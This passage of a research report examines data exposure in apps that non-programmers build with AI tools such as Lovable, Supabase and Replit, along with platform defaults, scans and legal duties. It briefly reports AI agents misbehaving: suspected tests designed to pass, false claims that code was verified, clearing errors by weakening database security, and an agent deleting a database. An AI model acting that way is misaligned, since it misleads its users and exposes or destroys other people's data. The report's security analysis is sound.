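*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 people who vibe code on YouTube. Seven built software on camera, in sessions totalling about 16 hours and 254 prompts, and 13 talked about their experiences. The researchers labelled what people did and said, then grouped the labels into broader findings. Five of the 20 had no formal training as programmers, and only two of those five built anything on camera. One of the two knew the project's files well enough to direct the AI to particular ones, so only the other clearly worked the way a maker does.

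This builder never opened a file in nearly five hours. Of 79 prompts, 43 contained pasted error messages, including 31 in a row, sent over about an hour, that contained nothing else. The builder said "I assume the AI knows what it's doing" while complaining that the same errors kept coming back. The video included a caution about trusting AI-generated code, yet the builder switched on the mode that lets Claude Code run commands without asking.

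The builder also had to ask the AI for the address of the app's admin page. Someone who doesn't know where that page is can't check who else can open it. When two database operations interfered with each other, the builder suggested adding delays, where a programmer would have used a lock. In the salon's app, a delay might make it rarer for two customers to book the same slot at once, but only a lock would prevent it.

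Some of the professionals were far more careful. One checked the results of 28 of 54 prompts, rejected five changes, and asked whether a new feature would create a vulnerability. Another suspected that the AI had designed its tests to pass. But a third professional, who was making a game partly outside their field, accepted every change and never read the code. Nearly 40% of this person's prompts repeated an earlier request without adding anything, about the same share as for the untrained builder. Some of the carelessness may have been for show, since one streamer told viewers that accepting everything unread was part of "full out" vibe coding.

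Eight of the 15 professionals and two of the five others criticised vibe coding for its security risks. The groups are too small to compare, but some non-programmers do know there is a problem. One of the two had asked professional developers to look for security issues. The other warned that running the AI's commands was like giving someone access to your computer, but had also believed for a while that the website they were building was a mobile app.

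### What makers say they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median rating.

| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Statistically reliable difference |
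|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks correct but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | No |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| I trust AI code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| I re-prompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The non-developers were about as wary of AI-written code as the professionals, but less able to act on it. They were the only group in which anyone reported never checking the code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it.

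Professionals and non-programmers probably meant different things by careful testing, even though their ratings for it were identical. A professional may read the code, while a salon owner most likely clicks through the app, which can look right even when strangers can read every booking.

The survey questions covered fragile code and hidden problems in general but didn't name security risks, so someone could agree that AI code hides problems without knowing that a stranger can query a database directly. When Fawzy and colleagues asked what would make AI code easier and safer to trust, participants mostly wanted reliable, correct results and mentioned safety and privacy least.

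Practice seems to matter more than job title in how people check and debug code. Once the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had vibe coded, and how much they coded without AI, their group no longer predicted either behavior. People who did more coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often and re-prompted less. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train makers. But a single survey can't show that practice causes checking, since careful people may be more likely to learn to code.

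The non-developers in this survey also only partly match the non-programmers this report covers. Only 46% said they never coded without AI, so the rest apparently did some coding on their own. About 78% used ChatGPT, the published list of tools included no hosted platforms, and only 17 of the 54 had built web or mobile apps. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

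### Confidence and security among programmers

In the best-known experiment on AI and secure coding, from 2023, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI model that is long out of date.

Most other experiments have not found that AI assistants make code less secure. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In one, with 58 students, those who had an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those who did not. In the other, with 25 participants, those with access to GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem, but access made no difference on the easier one.

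Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment of their own, in which 159 developers built part of a web app with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They told everyone to pay attention to security and scored the code on five kinds of flaw. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. They had chosen the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Every participant had at least a year of development experience, so the experiment can't show how someone with none would do.

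Misplaced confidence has proved more persistent. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), programmers who knew that the researchers would assess security set up encrypted connections and a login through an outside service. Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without AI, yet most participants were confident in their code. For the login task, only five people without AI and two with it recognised that their solution was insecure. So AI did not create the overconfidence, though it may add to it. Nobody has compared makers' confidence with the security of their apps in this way.

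Programmers who know about a risk may also fail to mention it to the AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes developers who discussed security risks in an interview and then did a coding task with an AI agent. None of them put a security requirement in their first prompt. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) reports a similar gap between awareness and behaviour among students, whose tasks did not mention security.

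Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, watched 21 people work on password storage with AI assistants. Participants put convenience ahead of security, but explicit security instructions could redirect them towards safe solutions. The salon owner has no researcher or employer to give such instructions, so they would have to come from the platform.

### Warnings, permission requests and sharing settings

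No published experiment appears to have tested whether makers understand and act on the security warnings, permission requests or sharing settings in AI app builders. This gap is serious because platforms often answer criticism by pointing out that the maker saw a scan result or chose a setting.

The closest evidence is Yan's experiment with people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated everyday assistant. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. These were much clearer than a typical database warning, but people still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. In the group that decided on every action separately, the approvals included:

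- 30 of 34 people for a call to the airport to confirm a flight
- 12 of 34 for permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- 12 of 34 for reading private messages
- 7 of 34 for posting publicly that the user was travelling

Most people would probably see the airport call as helpful, and approving it did little harm. The deletion is more worrying, because about a third of the participants allowed it even though they were told it was permanent. This group spent an average of 142 seconds on its 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Participants under each of Yan's three designs reported feeling highly in control, so a maker's satisfaction with a permission screen is weak evidence that it works.

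The public post, which about one person in five allowed, is the closest thing in the experiment to a sharing setting. A setting in an app builder may be harder to get right, because the public option may already be selected. Many Lovable users also misread such a setting, thinking that "public" applied only to their finished app. Nobody has measured how often people misread these settings.

Yan's figures could be too high or too low for makers. The participants had nothing of their own at stake, so a salon owner with real customers might take more care. But everyone understands what it means to delete a timesheet, whereas the owner may not understand a warning that row-level security is off.

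People struggle to find mistakes even when told to look for them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users judged plain-language explanations of AI-written data analysis, and the researchers rewarded them for distrusting the AI. Summarizing earlier research, Fawzy and colleagues write that people without training often can't reliably detect errors in AI-written code, even after an explicit warning. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to protect the salon's customers.

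Professionals at least have a way to decide which permission requests deserve attention. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. A maker can't sort requests this way if the screen shows only a command, which was the complaint in 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

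*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) compared security prompts, written guidelines and warnings about insecure suggestions. Its 76 freelance developers stored passwords with help from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to give such suggestions. A similar experiment with app makers is missing, but it would not be hard to run. A platform could show two versions of a warning to different makers and count how many fix the flaw.

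### Whether to educate makers

Dor Zvi of Red Access told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security." Zvi's mother builds apps with Lovable, and Zvi doubts she will think about role-based access, which gives different kinds of users different rights.

Others emphasize teaching. Fawzy and colleagues want courses to treat the evaluation of AI code as a skill of its own, including testing results and looking for unusual cases. According to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Feldman and Anderson found that even minimal computer science training improved people's prompts and the resulting code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) links both abilities to better vibe coding. Neither result shows that training makes the apps more secure.

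*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a woman with no programming experience, at the end of an online Google AI course, successfully built an app for managing school trips, tested it, and corrected its bugs. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) reports on an app that a non-developer and a developer tested together, with the non-developer doing about 80% of the work. The AI claimed after every round that its code was verified, but it kept making errors, which the pair found through further testing.

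So a patient non-programmer can learn to distrust the AI's assurances and find faults that show up in use. But a school-trips app would presumably hold children's details, and its maker could fix every visible bug while leaving those details exposed.

The findings mostly support Zvi's view of general security education. Makers already suspect that AI code has hidden problems, so more awareness would probably achieve little. They lack the ability to find and fix those problems. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, that ability came with programming experience, which a short course can't supply. If developers who have just discussed security risks leave them out of their prompts, non-programmers such as salon owners are unlikely to do better after watching a video.

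But Zvi asks for more than is necessary. Only makers whose apps hold other people's data need the training, and they could learn a few habits rather than access roles in the abstract. These habits could include opening the app while logged out to see what a stranger sees, and never pasting a secret key into the chat. Telling the AI that an app is meant for production also helped in the replay by Deng and colleagues. Nobody has tested whether makers would keep up such habits.

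In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, asks non-technical builders to be cautious with permission requests and to start from templates and a harness that are secure by default. The evidence for relying on caution is weak, because many people in Yan's experiment approved clearly described actions they had not asked for.

Makers do have to specify who should see what, because neither a template nor a model can reliably guess it. Zvi's mother may never think about role-based access, but she could probably say who should be able to see her customers' phone numbers if the platform prompted her before publication.

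## What happened when platforms changed their defaults and checks

Since 2025, several platforms have changed what they do by default. Some changes prevent a failure even if the maker does nothing. Others only warn the maker or offer a tool that the maker has to find and start.

| Date | Change | Failure it targets | Effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Supabase turns on row-level security for tables made in its dashboard | Tables without rules | Prevents | Tables an AI creates by other routes |
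| 2025 | Supabase cancels secret keys it finds in public GitHub code | Leaked secret keys | Limits the damage | Keys in browser code or chats |
| July 2025 | Base44 repairs its sign-up service | Strangers joining invitation-only apps | Prevents | Apps left open to everyone |
| December 2025 | Lovable makes new projects private | Strangers reading code and chats | Prevents | Older projects |
| April 2026 | Lovable offers simulated attacks through the security company Aikido | Flaws in the running app | Offers | Makers who do not buy one |
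| 30 May and 30 October 2026 | Supabase closes new tables until someone opens them | Tables opened by accident | Prevents | Existing tables |
| 1 June 2026 | Lovable scans every app at publication | Missing or loose database rules | Warns | Flaws in the app's own code |
| In force by December 2026 | Replit scans before publication | Insecure code and exposed keys | Warns or blocks, depending on a setting | Makers who leave the block off |

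### New tables that start closed

During 2025, Supabase began turning on row-level security for every table created in its dashboard (Supabase, 2026). Makers rarely create tables there, because the AI creates them by other routes. Supabase added a one-click setting to cover those routes, along with warning labels and emails about open tables, but the maker had to know about the setting or understand the emails. The other routes matter more each year, with AI agents now creating 60% of new Supabase databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

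Supabase's notice *Breaking Change* (28 April 2026) announced a new default for new tables, however they are created. Previously, anyone with the public key could reach a new table immediately unless row-level security stopped them. Under the new default, a table starts with no grants, so the database refuses every request made with the public key until someone adds grants. Supabase explained that when it launched, a person reviewed each change and turned on the security rules, but now an agent often creates the table and nobody reviews it.

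If the salon's AI created the bookings table without enabling row-level security, the old default would let a stranger read all three bookings while the app looked fine. Under the new default, the calendar would stay empty and the owner would complain.

The AI then has to repair the app, and the repair can undo the protection. The database's error message includes the exact command that would grant the missing access, so that an agent can correct itself. In Supabase's example, that command lets strangers read the table, so an agent that runs it and does nothing else exposes the bookings again. Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the rules as one unit, and asks platforms that create databases for their customers to bundle all three. A platform that bundled only the grants would remove the protection for all its makers. Deng and colleagues found agents clearing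 errors by weakening security, so this could happen often, but nobody has published a count.

Supabase began applying the default to new projects on 30 May, in a rollout it planned to spread over a few weeks. Abbi Labs confirms that existing projects followed on 30 October, but tables that already existed kept their access. If the salon's app dates from March, its bookings table is as open as before, while a waiting-list table added in November starts closed.

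Supabase had a practical reason to leave the old tables alone, since closing them would have broken working apps. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) warned developers that even the change for new tables would cause existing set-up scripts to fail if they created tables without grants. Supabase emailed the owners of every active project and flagged the tables worth reviewing. One recipient pasted the email into a support thread on Supabase's website because they were unsure what it meant for their project. A maker who has never heard of a grant would have at least as much trouble understanding the email.

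Supabase also stopped giving holders of the older public keys a list of a project's tables, in March 2026 for new projects and April for the rest, according to its *Changelog*. The change disrupted customers very little. Supabase reported in its notice about the list, also titled *Breaking Change*, that fewer than 0.1% of projects had requested it with that key in the previous day. But hiding the list doesn't protect the records. UpGuard, whose scan appeared five months later, found more than 16,000 open databases by trying one common table name.

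### Scans at publication

By November 2025, Lovable was already checking apps before publication. On 1 June 2026, it replaced a scan that took several minutes with an automatic one that takes 10 to 15 seconds, according to *How Lovable protects your apps automatically* (Lovable, 2026). The quick scan looks for missing or loose database rules and for outside packages with known flaws. It doesn't check the app's own code for logic errors.

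That is a large omission, because about three-quarters of the access-control flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues were in server code. The reversed check in the grading app that Khan examined was also in code, so the quick scan would probably have missed it.

Lovable's deep scan does read the code, and it checks whether the server follows the same ownership rules as the database. According to Lovable's *Security view*, the scan is free and usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, but makers have to start it themselves unless they are Enterprise customers, who can schedule it. Lovable recommends a deep scan before an app handles sensitive data, so the maker has to notice when that is about to happen. A salon's app, for example, handles sensitive data from its first booking, but nothing changes on the screen when it starts to.

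Makers can also ignore what the quick scan finds. If an app that uses Lovable's built-in backend has critical findings, clicking "Publish" opens a dialog with options that include sending the findings to the AI for repair or publishing anyway. A workspace administrator can block publication until someone resolves the critical findings. According to Lovable's documentation, this block is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. Enterprise customers are the most likely to have security staff. The salon owner, who has none, has to find the setting and turn it on, even though it makes publishing less convenient for them.

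Lovable's *What happens if I publish with critical findings?* advises anyone who must publish with open findings to document them and have a mitigation plan. This is ordinary advice for a company with engineers, but a salon owner would not know what to put in the plan.

Lovable can repair some problems itself. With auto-fix on, each build request also prompts the AI to look at up to three recent findings, limited to critical database problems and vulnerable packages. Auto-fix was opt-in at its launch, and it uses credits that makers pay for, which makes the safer setting more expensive. Lovable also gives each account ten free fixes that makers start by hand, and each becomes available again after 24 hours.

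Replit has a similar arrangement. While the agent builds, the platform reviews the files the agent changes for common insecure patterns and for keys written into the code. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes another scan before publication, with a setting that controls whether a critical finding blocks publication. According to Replit's security overview, this setting is in the advanced part of the publishing screen. A maker who is keen to publish has little reason to look there. A review of the whole codebase can take up to 15 minutes, and Replit's *Agent security scans* lists it as available only to paying customers.

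All of these scans run when someone publishes an app or requests a scan. An app that its maker published in 2025 and has not updated since may never go through the newer checks, even though its customers' records are still online.

### A rule that passes the check

A scan of database rules can check whether row-level security is on and whether any rule gives everyone access, but neither check establishes whether user B can read user A's bookings. Supabase's *Advisors* lists the tests that its checker applies. For the salon's table, the results would be as follows.

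| Rule on the bookings table | Test 1: is row-level security on? | Test 2: is the rule always true? | Who can read all three bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with row-level security off | No (error) | No rule to test | Anyone |
| Any logged-in user, written as "always true" for logged-in users | Yes (passes) | Yes (warning) | Anyone with an account |
| Any logged-in user, written as "the visitor has logged in" | Yes (passes) | No (passes) | Anyone with an account |
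| Owner only | Yes (passes) | No (passes) | Nobody |

The last two rows get identical results, although one rule protects the customers and the other exposes them to anyone who signs up. The second test looks for specific ways of writing "always true", such as "1 = 1". Supabase's list of patterns doesn't include a rule that checks only whether the visitor has logged in, although such a rule is always true for logged-in users.

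Even when the checker recognises the open rule, Supabase ranks it as a warning, below the error for a table with no row-level security. The lower rank makes sense because some data is meant to be widely readable. A shop wants everyone to see its products, and Supabase's own guide to row-level security includes an example that lets every logged-in user read all profiles. React Doctor, a separate code checker, deliberately does not flag an explicit rule that opens a table for reading, according to its documentation, *supabase rls policy risk*. If these tools treated every such rule as an error, they would raise so many false alarms that people would stop reading the results.

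Lovable's automatic check flags "a rule that lets everyone in". It is unclear whether this covers a rule that lets in anyone with an account, or whether Lovable would rate such a finding as critical. The publishing block applies only to critical findings, so an app with such a rule might still be published.

A checker could do better by looking at what a table holds. Supabase has a test for columns with names like "passport_number" or "diagnosis", but it runs only on tables where row-level security is off. A table of passport numbers with a rule that gives any logged-in user access would pass this test. The salon's table might pass even with row-level security off, because the test's list of names doesn't include phone numbers or email addresses. In that case, the more general test would catch it.

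Checks can also flag a correct design. The view that lets the salon's calendar show taken times has to bypass the "owner only" rule, but Supabase reports any view that bypasses row-level security as an error, whether it shows taken times or exposes everybody's phone number. If the AI clears the error by making the view obey the rule, each customer sees only their own bookings and the calendar again offers taken slots.

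Testing the running app avoids much of this guesswork. With two test accounts, a program can log in as user B, ask for user A's bookings and check whether the app returns them, however the rule was written. In April 2026 Supabase released a preview of a tool that runs read requests as different kinds of user and shows which rules apply, which is useful for someone who can write a database query. The simulated attacks that Lovable sells through Aikido are closer to what a maker needs, because AI agents attack the live app and report only problems they have confirmed. *Lovable denies data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty) dates that partnership to the week before Lovable's April 2026 incident with public projects. Aikido bills for the tests separately, so the makers who order one are likely to be those already worried about security.

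### Where keys are stored

If a maker pastes a secret key into the chat, Lovable detects it and helps store it on the server. The app's pages then call a server function that uses the key without sending it to the browser. After Wiz found apps whose login password was readable in the page's code, it worked with Lovable to change the AI model's standing instructions so that they tell it to treat secrets in browser code as a security risk.

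Lederer's scan found keys in the browser code of some Bolt apps but no Lovable apps, which is some evidence that storing keys on the server prevents exposure. Lederer compared the platforms at only one point in time, so the scan doesn't show whether Lovable's rate fell after any particular change, and the two platforms' customers may differ. But a rate of zero is what one would expect when a platform's default keeps keys out of the browser.

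Moving a key to the server hides it, but strangers may still be able to use it through the server. If the salon's server function sends text messages for anyone who calls it, a stranger can spend the owner's money without seeing the key. The function still has to check who is calling and whether they are authorised.

Supabase cancels a secret key that turns up in public code on GitHub and notifies the owner. In January 2026 it was working with GitHub to block such code before upload. Cancelling a key is a reasonable last resort because it takes no skill from the maker, but it may stop parts of the app, which the maker then has to get working again.

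Supabase made narrower access tokens generally available on 6 October 2026, so an owner can limit an agent's token to one project and to the permissions its task requires. Crane demanded something similar from Railway after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. But the narrower token is optional, and a maker who doesn't know that tokens differ will probably hand over whichever one the agent requests.

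### Private by default

In December 2025, Lovable made new projects private, which protected their source code and chats from other people on the platform. The setting applied to the project, not to the finished app. A salon's booking page, for example, still has to be public, and the change did not protect the records behind it. The change also left older free projects as they were. Halborn, a security company, warns in *Lovable data leak BOLA vulnerability and app security risks* that people who built apps before that date may still be exposing their code.

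Making finished apps private by default would mainly protect internal tools. Wiz found staff knowledge bases and chatbots on the open internet that nobody had meant to publish. A working setting that admits only invited users would have protected them, but Base44's setting did not work until July 2025.

Not every platform has moved in this direction. Grok Build launched well after the first reports of exposed internal apps, yet sharing by link was already selected in Claroc's test account. According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), the open apps included internal data from 30 organisations besides X and SpaceXSI. Replit's Masad told Axios that owners can change an app's privacy with a single click, but this helps only owners who know they need to change it.

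### Whether exposure fell

Nobody has shown that these changes reduced the share of exposed apps. In the largest relevant sample, Crissy Field's, 7,403 Lovable projects sent email addresses to visitors who had not logged in. Cornelißen treats this as a sign that little has changed since a smaller German scan in May 2026. The apps come from web pages archived between December 2025 and September 2026. Lovable was already running checks of some kind during that period, so the checks did not prevent every exposure.

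The figures can't show that the checks were useless either. The archive records when a page was online, not when someone built or last published the app. Many of the 7,403 projects could be older than the June scan. Others may have been scanned before their makers chose to publish them anyway, which would call for a different remedy.

Even a very effective default would lower the overall rate of exposed apps slowly, because it affects only new apps. Suppose 20% of older apps are exposed and a new default cuts the rate among new apps to 5%. If new apps make up a fifth of those online, the overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. The default would have prevented three-quarters of the exposures among new apps, but a scan of all apps would show a drop of only three percentage points, which a change in how the researchers chose their sample could easily hide.

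Comparing older and newer scans makes the trend even harder to determine. Exposure seems to have doubled from the 10.3% found in Lovable's showcase in 2025 if the newer figure is Crissy Field's rate for projects using Supabase (21%), but halved if it is Crissy Field's rate for all projects (4.7%). The Next Web reported that about 70% of Lovable apps had row-level security turned off entirely, and almost any later figure would look like progress compared with 70%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 10.3%, unless most of the apps held no data for the scan to find.

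A better test would sort apps by creation date and run the same scan on all of them. If exposure fell sharply among apps created just after a change, the change would be a likely cause. But Supabase's new default and Lovable's quick scan arrived within two days of each other. A drop among Lovable apps created in June 2026 could be due to either, or to a better model that Lovable adopted around the same time.

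Supabase's gradual rollout might separate them. For a few weeks, some new projects presumably had the closed default while others created on the same day did not. If the rollout order did not depend on who the customers were, comparing the two groups would be close to a proper experiment. Supabase should have the records to do this. UpGuard's scan can't replace this comparison, because it did not sort databases by age and appeared five weeks before the default reached existing projects.

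Lovable's scan is harder to evaluate in this way because it went to all users on the same day, so there is no unscanned group to compare against. Comparing makers who run the optional deep scan with those who don't would not solve this, because those who run it are probably more careful than average, and their apps might be safer even if the scan found nothing.

In Lovable's own testing, giving the scanner a record of a maker's earlier decisions about findings reduced ignored findings by about 20%. Makers may have fixed more problems, or the scanner may only have raised fewer alarms that they would have dismissed. Lovable has not published how many apps go live with an open critical finding, or how many makers fix one before publishing.

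### Who should secure the app

The platforms state in writing that customers must secure their own apps. Lovable's documentation tells makers, "You are still responsible for your app's security." Supabase says it secures the platform, while customers are responsible for security within their applications. Lovable used the same argument to dispute the CVE entry, which Intruder reproduces. Base44's Brodie says a publicly accessible app is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page is.

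This is partly right, because only the salon owner knows that the stylists' work numbers are public and the customers' numbers are not. Platforms also can't fix apps they can't identify, which was their complaint about Red Access. Masad added that Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press.

But this division of labour works only if customers can do their share, and the platforms sell their products partly by promising that they don't have to. In April 2025 Lovable told users that it would help keep their apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security", according to Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*. Lovable's June 2026 announcement tells solo builders that they don't need to know what row-level security policies are. A company can't reasonably say this and also expect the same people to notice that a policy is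 wrong. Dor Zvi's objection that the whole world can't learn security is even stronger for customers who have been told they don't need to.

Wiz describes the arrangement as shared responsibility, which is sensible but doesn't specify who does what. The work could be divided by ability. The maker would say in ordinary words who should see which information, and the platform would turn that into rules, test them and refuse to publish an app that fails. At present, platforms often leave the maker to judge a technical finding and decide whether to publish, even though the platform could judge the finding itself.

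Lovable said in November 2026 that it was considering suspending apps with serious exposures. Unlike its scans, suspension could protect customers even when an app's maker has lost interest or never reads the warnings. But Lovable would need much better evidence than a scan of database rules provides, because an app that sends records to strangers may only be showing its products or a menu. If Lovable suspended the salon's app by mistake on a Saturday, the salon would lose a day's bookings. Lovable would therefore have to confirm that the data is private, and probably warn the owner first unless the exposure is severe.

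### Legal duties

European Union law already treats the salon owner as responsible. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to use personal data must protect it with measures suited to the risk, and people who can't program are not exempt. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal use, such as an app for planning a couple's holiday, but it does cover a business's customer list.

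Article 33 requires the responsible person to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the responsible person must also tell the people affected. A platform that only stores the data on the salon's behalf must tell the owner without undue delay when it learns of a breach. Cornelißen notes that openly retrievable records may count as a notifiable breach and advises leaving the assessment to a data protection officer, which a small salon is unlikely to have.

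The three-day deadline is especially awkward for makers. They have to find out what was exposed, for how long and whether anyone copied it, but in practice the platform or the database company has most of that information.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. The act covers hardware and software products, but generally not websites or services that run entirely online. It may therefore cover a coding agent that people install on their computers, but probably not an app builder used in the browser or the salon's booking page. In 2025, the UK government and the National Cyber Security Centre published a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, under which vendors should build software that is secure by design.
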